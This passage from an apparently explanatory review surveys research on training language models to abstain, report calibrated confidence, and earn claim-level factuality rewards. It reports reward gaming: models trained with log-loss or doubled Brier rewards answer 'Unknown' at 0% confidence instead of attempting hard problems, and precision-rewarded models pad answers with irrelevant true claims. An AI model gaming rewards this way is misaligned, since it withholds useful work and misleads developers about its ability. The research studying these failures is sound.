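The first point of penalty was close to free. It removed nearly half the errors and cost less than one point of accuracy. The last step, from 5 to 10, was expensive: it avoided another 2.5 points of errors and lost 19 points of correct answers. That is a good trade only if an error is at least seven or eight times as bad as a correct answer is good. (Mohamadi and colleagues chose which training checkpoint to report using the same problems, so the results may be slightly flattering.)

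To check whether the penalised models were declining the right problems, Mohamadi and colleagues tested the model trained without a penalty on the problems each one usually declined. It solved only 34% of those the λ = 1 model declined and 75% of those the λ = 10 model declined, compared with 88.5% of all problems. The formula sets the λ = 10 model's threshold for answering at 91%, so declining problems that a similar model solves 75% of the time is consistent with it, though it may seem overcautious.

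Models that know less have to decline more often. On medical exam questions, Qwen3-1.7B got 50% right without a penalty. With a penalty of λ = 5, it answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. With λ = 10, it answered almost none. A hospital might reasonably prefer the λ = 5 model to one that is wrong half the time, but a model that answers so few questions won't be much use to it either.

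The MATH experiment also tested whether the model should decide for itself when to decline. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another copy to state its confidence, using a reward like the one Damani and colleagues proposed, and then applied the threshold t to that number outside the model. With λ = 1, the two approaches did about equally well. With λ = 10, both gave wrong answers to just under 3% of problems, but the model that decided for itself got 63% right, while the one with the external threshold got 43%. Small errors in stated confidence matter a lot near a threshold of 0.91, because the stated confidence for many correct answers is just below it.

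This approach requires a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a single model instead, with penalties drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

They suggest that the model learned an easier solution. A model that ignores the stated penalty can still do fairly well by learning a single policy for the average penalty, which here is 3.6. To do better, it has to learn how to adjust its behaviour to the penalty in the prompt. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 slightly outperformed the one trained on all five. Separate models are therefore a workaround for a training problem, and a better training method might make them unnecessary.

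### Is it enough to state the penalty?

Adding a sentence to a prompt is much cheaper than training. If a model can already roughly estimate p, stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt may be enough, without further training.

Kalai and colleagues propose this as a reform of testing. In what they call an open-rubric evaluation, each question comes with its scoring rule. For example, if correct answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1, the model should abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right. They want developers to add such rules to existing major benchmarks, since leaderboards tend to leave out specialised hallucination tests. A good model would then adjust how readily it guesses to the penalty for wrong answers, as students do in exams with different marking schemes.

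In February 2026 they tried this on four frontier models, using the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The prompts offered credit for abstaining, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, corresponding to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. The table gives each model's average score per question with a 1-point penalty for errors. The last column adds the check described earlier, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers differ.

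| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and adding the check helped them all further. The check even raised accuracy slightly when the models were told that errors carried no penalty, whereas in the ordinary test it had lowered accuracy for all four. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because Kalai and colleagues changed the check for this condition so that the model picked the better of its two answers and did not abstain. Still, it shows how stating the rule in a test can let a developer adopt a method that reduces errors without getting a lower score.

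The models did much worse at higher penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that models responded even less. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, a prompt with the scoring rule and an instruction to maximise the expected reward. Penalties ranged from 1 to 100. On school mathematics, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 6% wrong loses about five points per question on average.

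In one case, with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a word problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest response. It wrote "I don't know", then gave a wrong number.

The two studies used different kinds of question. SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, and most of the models in Kalai and colleagues' study got about half or more of them wrong. The 11 models in Mohamadi and colleagues' study got 85% to 96% of the school mathematics right, so they had less to be unsure about, and a model can always give an answer by doing a calculation or choosing from a list of options. The study's results suggest that difficulty matters. On graduate-level science questions, where accuracy was between 24% and 74%, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and several other models also responded to the penalty.

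The wording also differed. Kalai and colleagues offered credit for abstaining, while Mohamadi and colleagues threatened a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. This difference may not explain much, because a small test by Kalai and colleagues found similar scores with penalty wording. Kalai and colleagues also used newer models. Both studies found that models react far too little when the stakes are high, so they contradict each other less sharply than they first seem to.

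Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, offer more evidence on wording. In their prompt, they told the model it would score 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. They also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". They tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about little-known subjects. When a model abstained, they made it give a best guess to see what it would otherwise have answered.

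GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions under a plain prompt, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and still gave 81% of those that would have been right, so its abstentions were far from random. Every part of the prompt contributed. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions. Without the request for a confidence score, it answered 25% and was worse at choosing which ones to answer.

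Even so, it answered too often for the payoffs it was given. Under those payoffs, answering scores better than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, but only 64.5% of its answers were correct. Its answers therefore scored 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points on average, less than the 0.4 for abstaining. The same was true of the other two models in the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B.

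Zong and colleagues also multiplied each payoff by 100 in turn. For GPT-5 mini, the reward for abstaining mattered far more than the penalty for errors. This would be odd if the model were calculating expected rewards, because raising the penalty to 100 should push its threshold for answering from 0.7 to 0.99. Instead, "+40 points for 'I don't know'" seems to encourage the model to abstain regardless of the expected reward. If so, developers can use stated payoffs to make a model more or less cautious but shouldn't expect it to apply a particular threshold.

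Simply allowing a model to abstain has even less predictable effects. With a prompt that allowed "I don't know" but left out payoffs and confidence, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

The cleanest comparison between prompting and training comes from Mohamadi and colleagues' medical experiment, which used the same model and prompt wording for both. Before penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered the model's abstention rate from 6.6% to 5.9%, when it should have raised it. After training, the model for λ = 1 abstained on 46% of questions and the model for λ = 5 on 93%. The model was small, and larger ones respond better to instructions, but for now stating a penalty seems useful as a supplement to training rather than a replacement.

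### What a single penalty leaves out

A developer has to choose λ before training, but the harm an error does depends on who is asking and why. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. The second is more dangerous, especially if the number is too high. The developer of a single-purpose tool can estimate a suitable penalty, but a general chatbot answers both kinds of question, and its users rarely mention how sure they need it to be.

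Mohamadi and colleagues respond by using several models in sequence. The question is given to the most cautious model first, and each abstention passes it on to a less cautious one. On MATH, the full sequence from λ = 10 down to λ = 0 got 90% right with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 model got 91% right, but took about ten times as many attempts. The full sequence got the other 10% wrong, because the last model answers everything that the others decline. Without that last model, the sequence got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the λ = 1 model alone (87.6% and 6.3%). Sequences can save computation, but somebody still has to decide where to stop, which is the same choice as picking λ.

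A second objection is that a three-way reward depends on very little of what a model believes. Suppose one doctor's assistant gives two diagnoses chances of 45% and 44%, while another gives its best diagnosis 45% and spreads the rest over twenty others. With λ = 1, both should reply "I don't know", although the first could have narrowed the search to two diseases.

Burns's two models are equally likely to give the right answer, but the second is far more likely to say "I don't know". A test that scores only each model's most likely response gives both full marks. This is less of a problem in training, because GRPO samples several responses. With λ = 1, samples from the first model would earn about −0.19 on average and samples from the second about +0.19, so the reward favours the second. But it still can't reward either model for reporting how its belief is divided.

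The same limit applies to the answers a model does give. With λ = 1, an answer that is 51% likely to be right and one that is 99% likely both clear the threshold, and the reward doesn't encourage the model to tell the user which is which. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstained is a deliberate simplification that leaves out answers like "I would guess". To know how far to trust an answer, the user also needs the model to report its confidence.

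## Second view: score the confidence the model states

An error penalty trains the model to decide whether an answer is worth giving. The second proposal leaves that decision to the user. The model always answers and states its confidence, q, and the reward depends on how well q fits the outcome. Someone settling a pub argument can accept an answer at 60%, while an engineer looking up the capacity of a lift can double-check anything below 99%. The same model serves both users, so its developer doesn't have to choose a single λ in advance.

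A model that states its confidence also gives users information they would lose if it abstained. With λ = 1, users never see an answer with a 49% chance of being right, even if they could have checked it in seconds. Other programs can use the stated confidence to choose between answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than under a majority vote.

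Scoring stated confidence may also help training. Damani and colleagues point out that a model that learns to decline hard questions may stop trying to solve them and so never learn how. A model that always answers keeps trying, and training can use even its wrong answers if the reward depends on q. A wrong answer given with 20% confidence then earns more than one given with 90%, so even a group of wrong answers provides a training signal for GRPO, and the update lowers the model's confidence on that kind of question.

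All of this requires q to be close to p, so the average reward must be highest when the model reports the true probability.

### Why the Brier score favours honest reports

Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a developer penalises the gap between q and the outcome, so the penalty is 1 − q for a correct answer and q for a wrong one. If p is 0.6, reporting 60% gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while reporting 100% gives only 0.4. Training with this score would push every confidence to 0% or 100%. The PPO-C reward described earlier has the same flaw.

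A proper scoring rule is a score for stated confidence whose expected value is best when q equals p. The Brier score, which squares the gap, is one. A correct answer costs (1 − q)² and a wrong one costs q², so the average cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's report q doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest report (q = p) has the lowest average penalty. When p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.40 for reporting certainty (q = 1).

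This works without anyone knowing p. Each answer is either right or wrong, but over many questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, stating 60% confidence gives the lowest total penalty.

The other common choice is the logarithmic score, or log loss, which gives a penalty of −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also proper, but unlike the Brier penalty, it has no maximum. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 99% to 99.9% increases the log loss from 4.6 to 6.9 but barely changes the Brier penalty, which is already close to its maximum of 1.

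A proper score isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't measure whether the answers are any good. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained to answer questions and trained it further with the Brier score alone. It began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

### RLCR: correctness plus the Brier score

The remedy Damani and colleagues propose is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which combines the two goals in one reward:

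reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the average Brier cost from p gives an expected reward of

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

An honest report therefore scores p² on average. The table shows what a model can score when its answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at p = 0.6 |
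|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The first and last rows match the error penalty with λ = 1. An answer given with full confidence earns 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and an answer given with no confidence earns 0, like an abstention. RLCR also scores the confidence levels in between.

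Under the theorem behind RLCR, the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², so among answers with honest confidence, it is highest for the one most likely to be right. The calibration term therefore gives the model no reason to prefer a worse answer.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the paragraphs needed for a third of the questions, only one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. It wrote its working, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and finally its confidence q. The researchers trained it using GRPO with 32 responses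 per question, but did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. That division changes how much each question's group of responses counts, while the theorem is about the plain average.

The test used 1,000 other questions, each with both key paragraphs. The table compares RLCR with the same seven-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. It also compares RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence value for that ordinary model's answers.

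| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary training, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary training, classifier (log loss) | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary training, classifier (Brier) | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
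| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, and the loss of 0.9 points of accuracy could be chance. However, a model with 62.1% accuracy could get a Brier score of 0.24 by stating 62% confidence for every answer. Most of the improvement in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 could therefore come from lowering confidence on all answers alike. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, though token probabilities ranked the answers slightly better despite being very poorly calibrated.

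The classifiers were the strongest alternatives to RLCR and came close to it on every measure. Each is a second model of the same size, trained to read the question and the first model's working and predict whether the answer is right. On familiar questions, RLCR's main advantage is therefore that a developer needs one large model instead of two. The probe takes much less compute, because it applies a simple linear formula to the first model's internal activations, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

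On mathematics, the classifiers had the same ECE as RLCR, 0.10, but a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. Damani and colleagues found that the RLCR model's analyses of mathematical answers were generic and rarely referred to particular steps. When they fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, before RLCR, the AUROC rose to 0.78 and the ECE fell to 0.08. The benefit of RLCR also varies between models. For Qwen3-8B, a newer model, it lowered the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

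The written analysis improves calibration less than the reward does. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its answer before stating q lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 but more than halved the length of its responses, which might be worthwhile for a busy service.

Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with the first view. They trained a model with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its ECE was 0.31. This is a harsh test, because the model's training didn't reward accurate confidence estimates. The result still supports the point that learning which side of a threshold p falls on doesn't teach a model to report p.

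### When the score rewards wrong answers

Adding a reward for correctness doesn't make every proper score safe. Suppose a developer replaces the Brier score in RLCR with log loss. A model with a 60% chance of being right that honestly reports 60% earns, on average,

0.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.07

If a model honestly reports 60% confidence, its unavoidable average log loss is 0.67, which exceeds its average correctness reward of 0.6. It would score better by writing gibberish and stating 0% confidence, which gets no correctness reward and no calibration penalty, for a total of 0. Under the Brier score, the unavoidable penalty for the honest report is only 0.24, so the honest report scores better than gibberish.

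Damani and colleagues showed this on a toy task. The model sees up to five numbers from 0 to 4, drawn from a hidden distribution, and has to predict the next. It can also answer −1, which is never right. After training with log loss, the model answered −1 with 0% confidence almost every time. With the Brier score, it made real predictions and got 34% right, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, though, training with log loss worked normally, giving 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, so the problem might have seemed theoretical.

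*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, by Tan, Lin and colleagues, works out exactly which rewards are open to this kind of gaming. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A model can't gain by gaming if three conditions hold:

1. f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q for every q between 0 and 1, where the dashes mean slopes.
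2. That shared ratio is never positive.
3. As q approaches 0, f(q) is at least as large as g(q).

The first condition comes from requiring honest reporting to maximise the average reward, p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q). For the maximum to be at q = p, the slope there must be zero. The second condition ensures that this point is a maximum rather than a minimum. It also means that stating higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. If the ratio is always negative, only honest reporting maximises the average reward. The right-or-wrong reward meets both conditions because its ratio is zero everywhere, but it doesn't depend on q.

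The third condition rules out the gibberish. Under the first condition, an honest model's average reward rises with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, this rate is never negative if f is at least as high as g at zero confidence. An answer more likely to be correct then never gets a lower average reward. RLCR passes because f and g both start at 0. Log loss fails because f starts at minus infinity. The Brier score also fails if the developer doubles its weight, because f then starts at −1. With the doubled Brier score, gibberish gets a higher average reward than an honest attempt whenever p is below 0.5. With log loss at full weight, it does so when p is below about 0.65.

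Tan and colleagues then looked for gaming in practice, using a three-billion-parameter model. The table shows its accuracy at three levels of difficulty after training with different rewards. One dataset is a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs missing at random, and the other is DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy | Medium | Hard |
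|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The drop in correct answers on HotpotQA fits the theory. Double Brier removed about a sixth of the correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones, and log loss did more damage throughout. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On an easier mathematics set, where the model got 95% of the easy problems right, the same rewards did little harm to accuracy on those problems. This pattern could make gaming hard to notice, because overall accuracy may keep rising during training while the model stops attempting the hardest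 questions.

A reply of "Unknown" with 0% confidence is hardly dishonest. A reward that fails the third condition in effect contains a hidden error penalty. With log loss at full weight, answering is worthwhile only above the same confidence threshold as with a λ of about 1.8. A developer might want such a threshold but would presumably prefer to choose it. The collapse on DeepMath also went further than the reward justifies. A model that gets 53% of the easy problems right must have better than even odds on some of them, and answering those still earns a higher expected reward under double Brier.

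It is unclear why the log-loss version collapsed in one HotpotQA experiment and not in the other. Damani and colleagues suspect that both the data and the size of the model matter. Developers can use the theory to identify which rewards carry the risk, but not yet to predict when a model will learn to exploit the loophole during training. Reducing the weight on log loss to about 0.19 seems to be enough in practice. Gaming then increases the expected reward only when p is below about 1%, and Tan and colleagues saw no sign of it.

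### Choosing which way to err

Many rewards pass all three conditions, and a perfect learner would state q = p under any of them. Real models make errors in their stated confidence, and the rewards differ in how they penalise those errors. RLCR's penalty for misreporting is (q − p)², so it penalises overstating and understating confidence by the same amount equally. Tan and colleagues construct other rewards that penalise the two unequally, and arrange them in a range from overconfident to underconfident. The right-or-wrong reward, which has no penalty for misreporting, is at the overconfident end. RLCR is in the middle. A hybrid that gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one is at the underconfident end.

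If p is again 0.6, reporting either 40% or 80% lowers the average reward by 0.04 under RLCR. The hybrid also lowers it by 0.04 for reporting 40%, but by 0.08 for reporting 80%, so a model that is unsure of p does better to err on the low side.

Across three small models and four datasets, rewards nearer the underconfident end generally produced less overconfident models, except for one model that often failed to follow the required format. On DeepMath, accuracy was 13 to 20 points lower with the hybrid than with the right-or-wrong reward, even though the hybrid meets all three conditions. The conditions ensure that a wrong answer never receives a higher reward than an honest attempt, but they don't guarantee that training will go smoothly.

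### Averaging the error penalties

The first two views are connected, although the first trains a decision and the second trains a stated confidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that RLCR's reward is an average of error penalties. They turned to this approach after they trained a single model with a randomly drawn threshold in each prompt and it largely ignored the threshold.

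The derivation starts from the reward for a threshold t, which is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Multiplying all three by 2(1 − t) and adding 2t − 1 gives

- 1 for a correct answer
- 2t − 1 for an abstention
- −1 for a wrong answer

This rescaling keeps every reward between −1 and 1, whereas the original penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. For any given t, the rescaling doesn't affect whether answering beats abstaining.

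Now let the model answer and state q, and suppose that a user with threshold t sees the answer only if q is at least t. The developer doesn't know t, so the model's reward is the average over every t from 0 to 1. If the answer is correct, thresholds below q contribute 1 each, for a total of q. Thresholds above q count as abstentions and contribute the integral of 2t − 1 from q to 1, which is q − q². The total is

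q + q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

If the answer is wrong, thresholds below q contribute −q in total and those above q again contribute q − q², which sums to −q². This total and the one for a right answer are exactly RLCR's rewards. RLCR therefore trains a model for a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Other populations lead to other rewards. If the developer averages the original error penalties evenly, without rescaling them, the result is the hybrid at the underconfident end of the range, because the very large penalties for high thresholds dominate the average. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which yields a version of the log score. They leave out the most extreme thresholds, so right and wrong answers earn the same reward at the lowest confidence, as the third condition requires. Tan and colleagues prove that every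 reward that meets their conditions is a weighted average of error penalties, apart from constants added to the rewards.

Choosing a score for confidence is therefore a choice about which users matter most. Spreading weight evenly across thresholds gives little weight to users with very strict ones. Suppose p is 0.93 and the model states 0.88. This lowers RLCR's average reward by only 0.0025. But a user with λ = 10 has a threshold of 0.91 and doesn't see the answer, which would have been worth 0.23 on average under that penalty. This probably helps explain why, in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment with λ = 10, an external threshold on stated confidence preserved far fewer correct answers than a model trained for that penalty. A developer who expects strict users could give high thresholds more weight, though the score would then serve other users somewhat less well.

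### Other ways to train the number

RLCR improves answers and confidence together. A developer who is happy with a model's answers can train the confidence alone, which removes any risk of gaming. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) does this with the log score. The model answers the question, and training treats that answer as fixed text. The model then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which is converted to a probability q. The reward is ln q if the answer was right and ln(1 − q) if it was wrong. Because ln 0 is negative infinity, the method keeps q slightly away from 0 and 1.

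On trivia questions, this lowered the ECE of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The two fixes for biased reward models described earlier did far worse on the same test, with ECEs of 0.33 for PPO-M and 0.36 for PPO-C. A probe on the model's internal activations had a slightly lower ECE than the trained model (0.019 against 0.023) but also a lower AUROC (0.82). On the four other models tested, the probe had the lower ECE every time, and the trained model had the higher AUROC for three. Before this training, the models evidently already contained information about which answers were wrong, and the reward taught them to express it.

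This design does not improve the answers themselves. Training answers and confidence together may also help calibration. Damani and colleagues adapted the design to HotpotQA by taking a model they had already trained for accuracy and applying the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.53, while RLCR, which trained the analysis, confidence and answers together, had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

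Reinforcement learning isn't essential either. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune a model directly on its probabilities for the confidence tokens. After the model has written an answer and the word "Confidence:", they read off the probability wᵢ that it gives to each whole number i from 0 to 100. The loss is

Σ wᵢ × (correctness − i/100)²

This loss is the Brier score the model would get on average if it sampled its confidence from those probabilities. It covers all 101 numbers at once, whereas reinforcement learning scores only the ones the model happens to write. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p. Earlier fine-tuning methods needed a target confidence for each example, such as the model's average accuracy on similar questions, but this one needs only a label for whether the answer was right.

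On HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Mistral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. A proof about the minimum of a loss doesn't show how close training will get to it. Like the previous method, this one leaves the answers unchanged.

A developer who trains with PPO may already have a confidence estimate. PPO compares each reward with a prediction from a second network, called the critic, which learns by minimising the squared error of its predictions. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, that squared error is the Brier score and the critic's prediction is an estimate of p. Wu and colleagues measured calibration error on 100 very hard mathematics problems, using a smoothed version of ECE. The error was 0.06 for the critic, 0.18 for the stated confidence of a model trained with RLCR's reward, and 0.56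 for a model trained only to be right. The critic and the RLCR model were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. Each had the lower calibration error on one of two easier sets of competition problems.

The critic is a strong baseline given that it needs no extra training, but its estimates aren't part of what the model writes. To show users a confidence score, a developer has to keep running the critic as a second network, and GRPO doesn't train a critic. The critic's estimates also transferred less well to factual questions than stated confidence did.

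Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, extend RLCR by having the model state its confidence r in its reasoning as well as its confidence q in its answer. They are concerned that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, or report high confidence in an answer after rating its reasoning as doubtful. The reward is RLCR's reward minus 0.4(q − r)² if the answer is correct, or minus 0.15r² if it is wrong. The first penalty encourages the model to keep q and r close, and the second discourages high confidence in reasoning that led to an error.

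With Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from RLCR's 0.22 to 0.18 and raised accuracy from 54.8% to 56.5%, close to the 56.9% of ordinary training. Lee and Lee then shuffled the stated confidences at random among the answers to test whether the better calibration came from giving doubtful answers lower confidence. They take the result as evidence that it did, but the shuffled confidences still had an ECE of 0.19. About three-quarters of the improvement in ECE over RLCR therefore remained after shuffling, which suggests that it came mostly from a better overall level of confidence.

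The extra terms also break RLCR's guarantee, because the reward no longer favours the true probability. When p is 0.6, the average reward is highest if the model states a q of 0.57 and an r of 0.46. This q is slightly below p, which may help a model that tends towards overconfidence. The size of the error depends on the weights of 0.4 and 0.15, so changing them will change it.

All of these methods depend on the grader. A model learns to report the probability p that the grader will accept its answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is true. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues accepted only exact matches, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong and lowered q. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted trivia answers that shared enough words with the reference, which could let some wrong answers through. Each method also needs a single verdict of right or wrong,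 and there isn't one for a page of text that contains nine true statements and one false one.

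## Third view: check every claim in a long answer

Suppose a model writes a short biography with ten claims, eight true and two invented. A right-or-wrong reward gives the whole text one score. If one error is enough to fail it, the biography gets 0, the same as one in which all ten claims are false. Most long answers would fail. If each claim independently has an 80% chance of being true, all ten are true only 11% of the time. When every response in a group gets 0, GRPO has no signal to train on. Stating a single confidence for the whole answer isn't much better, because a reader can't tell from "11% sure" which sentence to check.

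The third proposal is to judge each claim separately. Readers often use long answers one claim at a time, and someone looking for a date of birth isn't harmed by a mistake about a later job. Separate verdicts also let training distinguish a response with two errors from one with nine. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies the same idea to a model's reasoning. It adds the average factuality of the steps to the reward for a correct final answer, because a single right-or-wrong reward per response makes the updates noisy.

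### From text to reward

Claim-level rewards mostly borrow a procedure that researchers developed for testing models:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own. "She moved there in 1921 to study chemistry" becomes one claim about the date and another about the reason, with the name and the city filled in.
2. A search engine looks for evidence on each claim.
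3. A second language model reads the evidence and labels each claim supported or unsupported.
4. A formula combines the labels into a reward.

VeriScore, a widely used checker of this kind, originally took about two minutes per response, which is too slow when training must check every sampled answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

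The formula in the last step matters most. Let n be the number of claims and s the number the checker finds supported. The simplest reward is precision, s/n. The table compares precision with smoothed precision, s/(n + 1), with an all-or-nothing reward, and with a points system that adds 0.4 for each true claim and subtracts 0.6 for each false one. The comparison assumes a perfect checker.

| Answer | Precision | Smoothed precision | All-or-nothing | Points |
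|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, two false | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Only the eight true claims | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 | 3.2 |
| One safe claim | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.4 |
| All ten, plus twenty true but irrelevant claims | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0 | 10.0 |

If answers are scored by precision, "She was a scientist" gets the same score as eight accurate facts about her life. A model can also raise its precision without removing either false claim, by adding true statements that nobody asked for. Smoothing fixes the first problem but makes the second worse, because adding those statements now scores slightly higher than deleting both false claims.

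Both problems occur in practice. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained one base model with five published methods. The method with the highest precision on biographies left the model giving very brief answers, with an average of 0.4 supported claims each, compared with 12 before retraining. That method used short answers in training, so the model may not have been exploiting a precision reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw padding in early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

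Even when claims are checked separately, GRPO usually receives one number per response and applies it to every token. If the ten-claim biography scores above its group's average, the update makes its two false claims more likely along with the eight true ones. False claims become rarer only because, over many groups, the responses that contain them tend to score lower.

### Adding a reward for relevance

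Chen, Kulikov and colleagues propose a reward with three parts:

s/(n + 1) + a × ln(1 + s) + b × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first part is smoothed precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to stop padding. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several values of a and b and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

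| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

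Training for precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, probably because smoothing favours longer answers at the same precision, but it hurt the win rate. Adding the detail reward improved both factual measures but produced the least helpful model in the table. Adding the relevance reward instead lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate above 50%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose this version, which has no separate reward for detail, as their main model.

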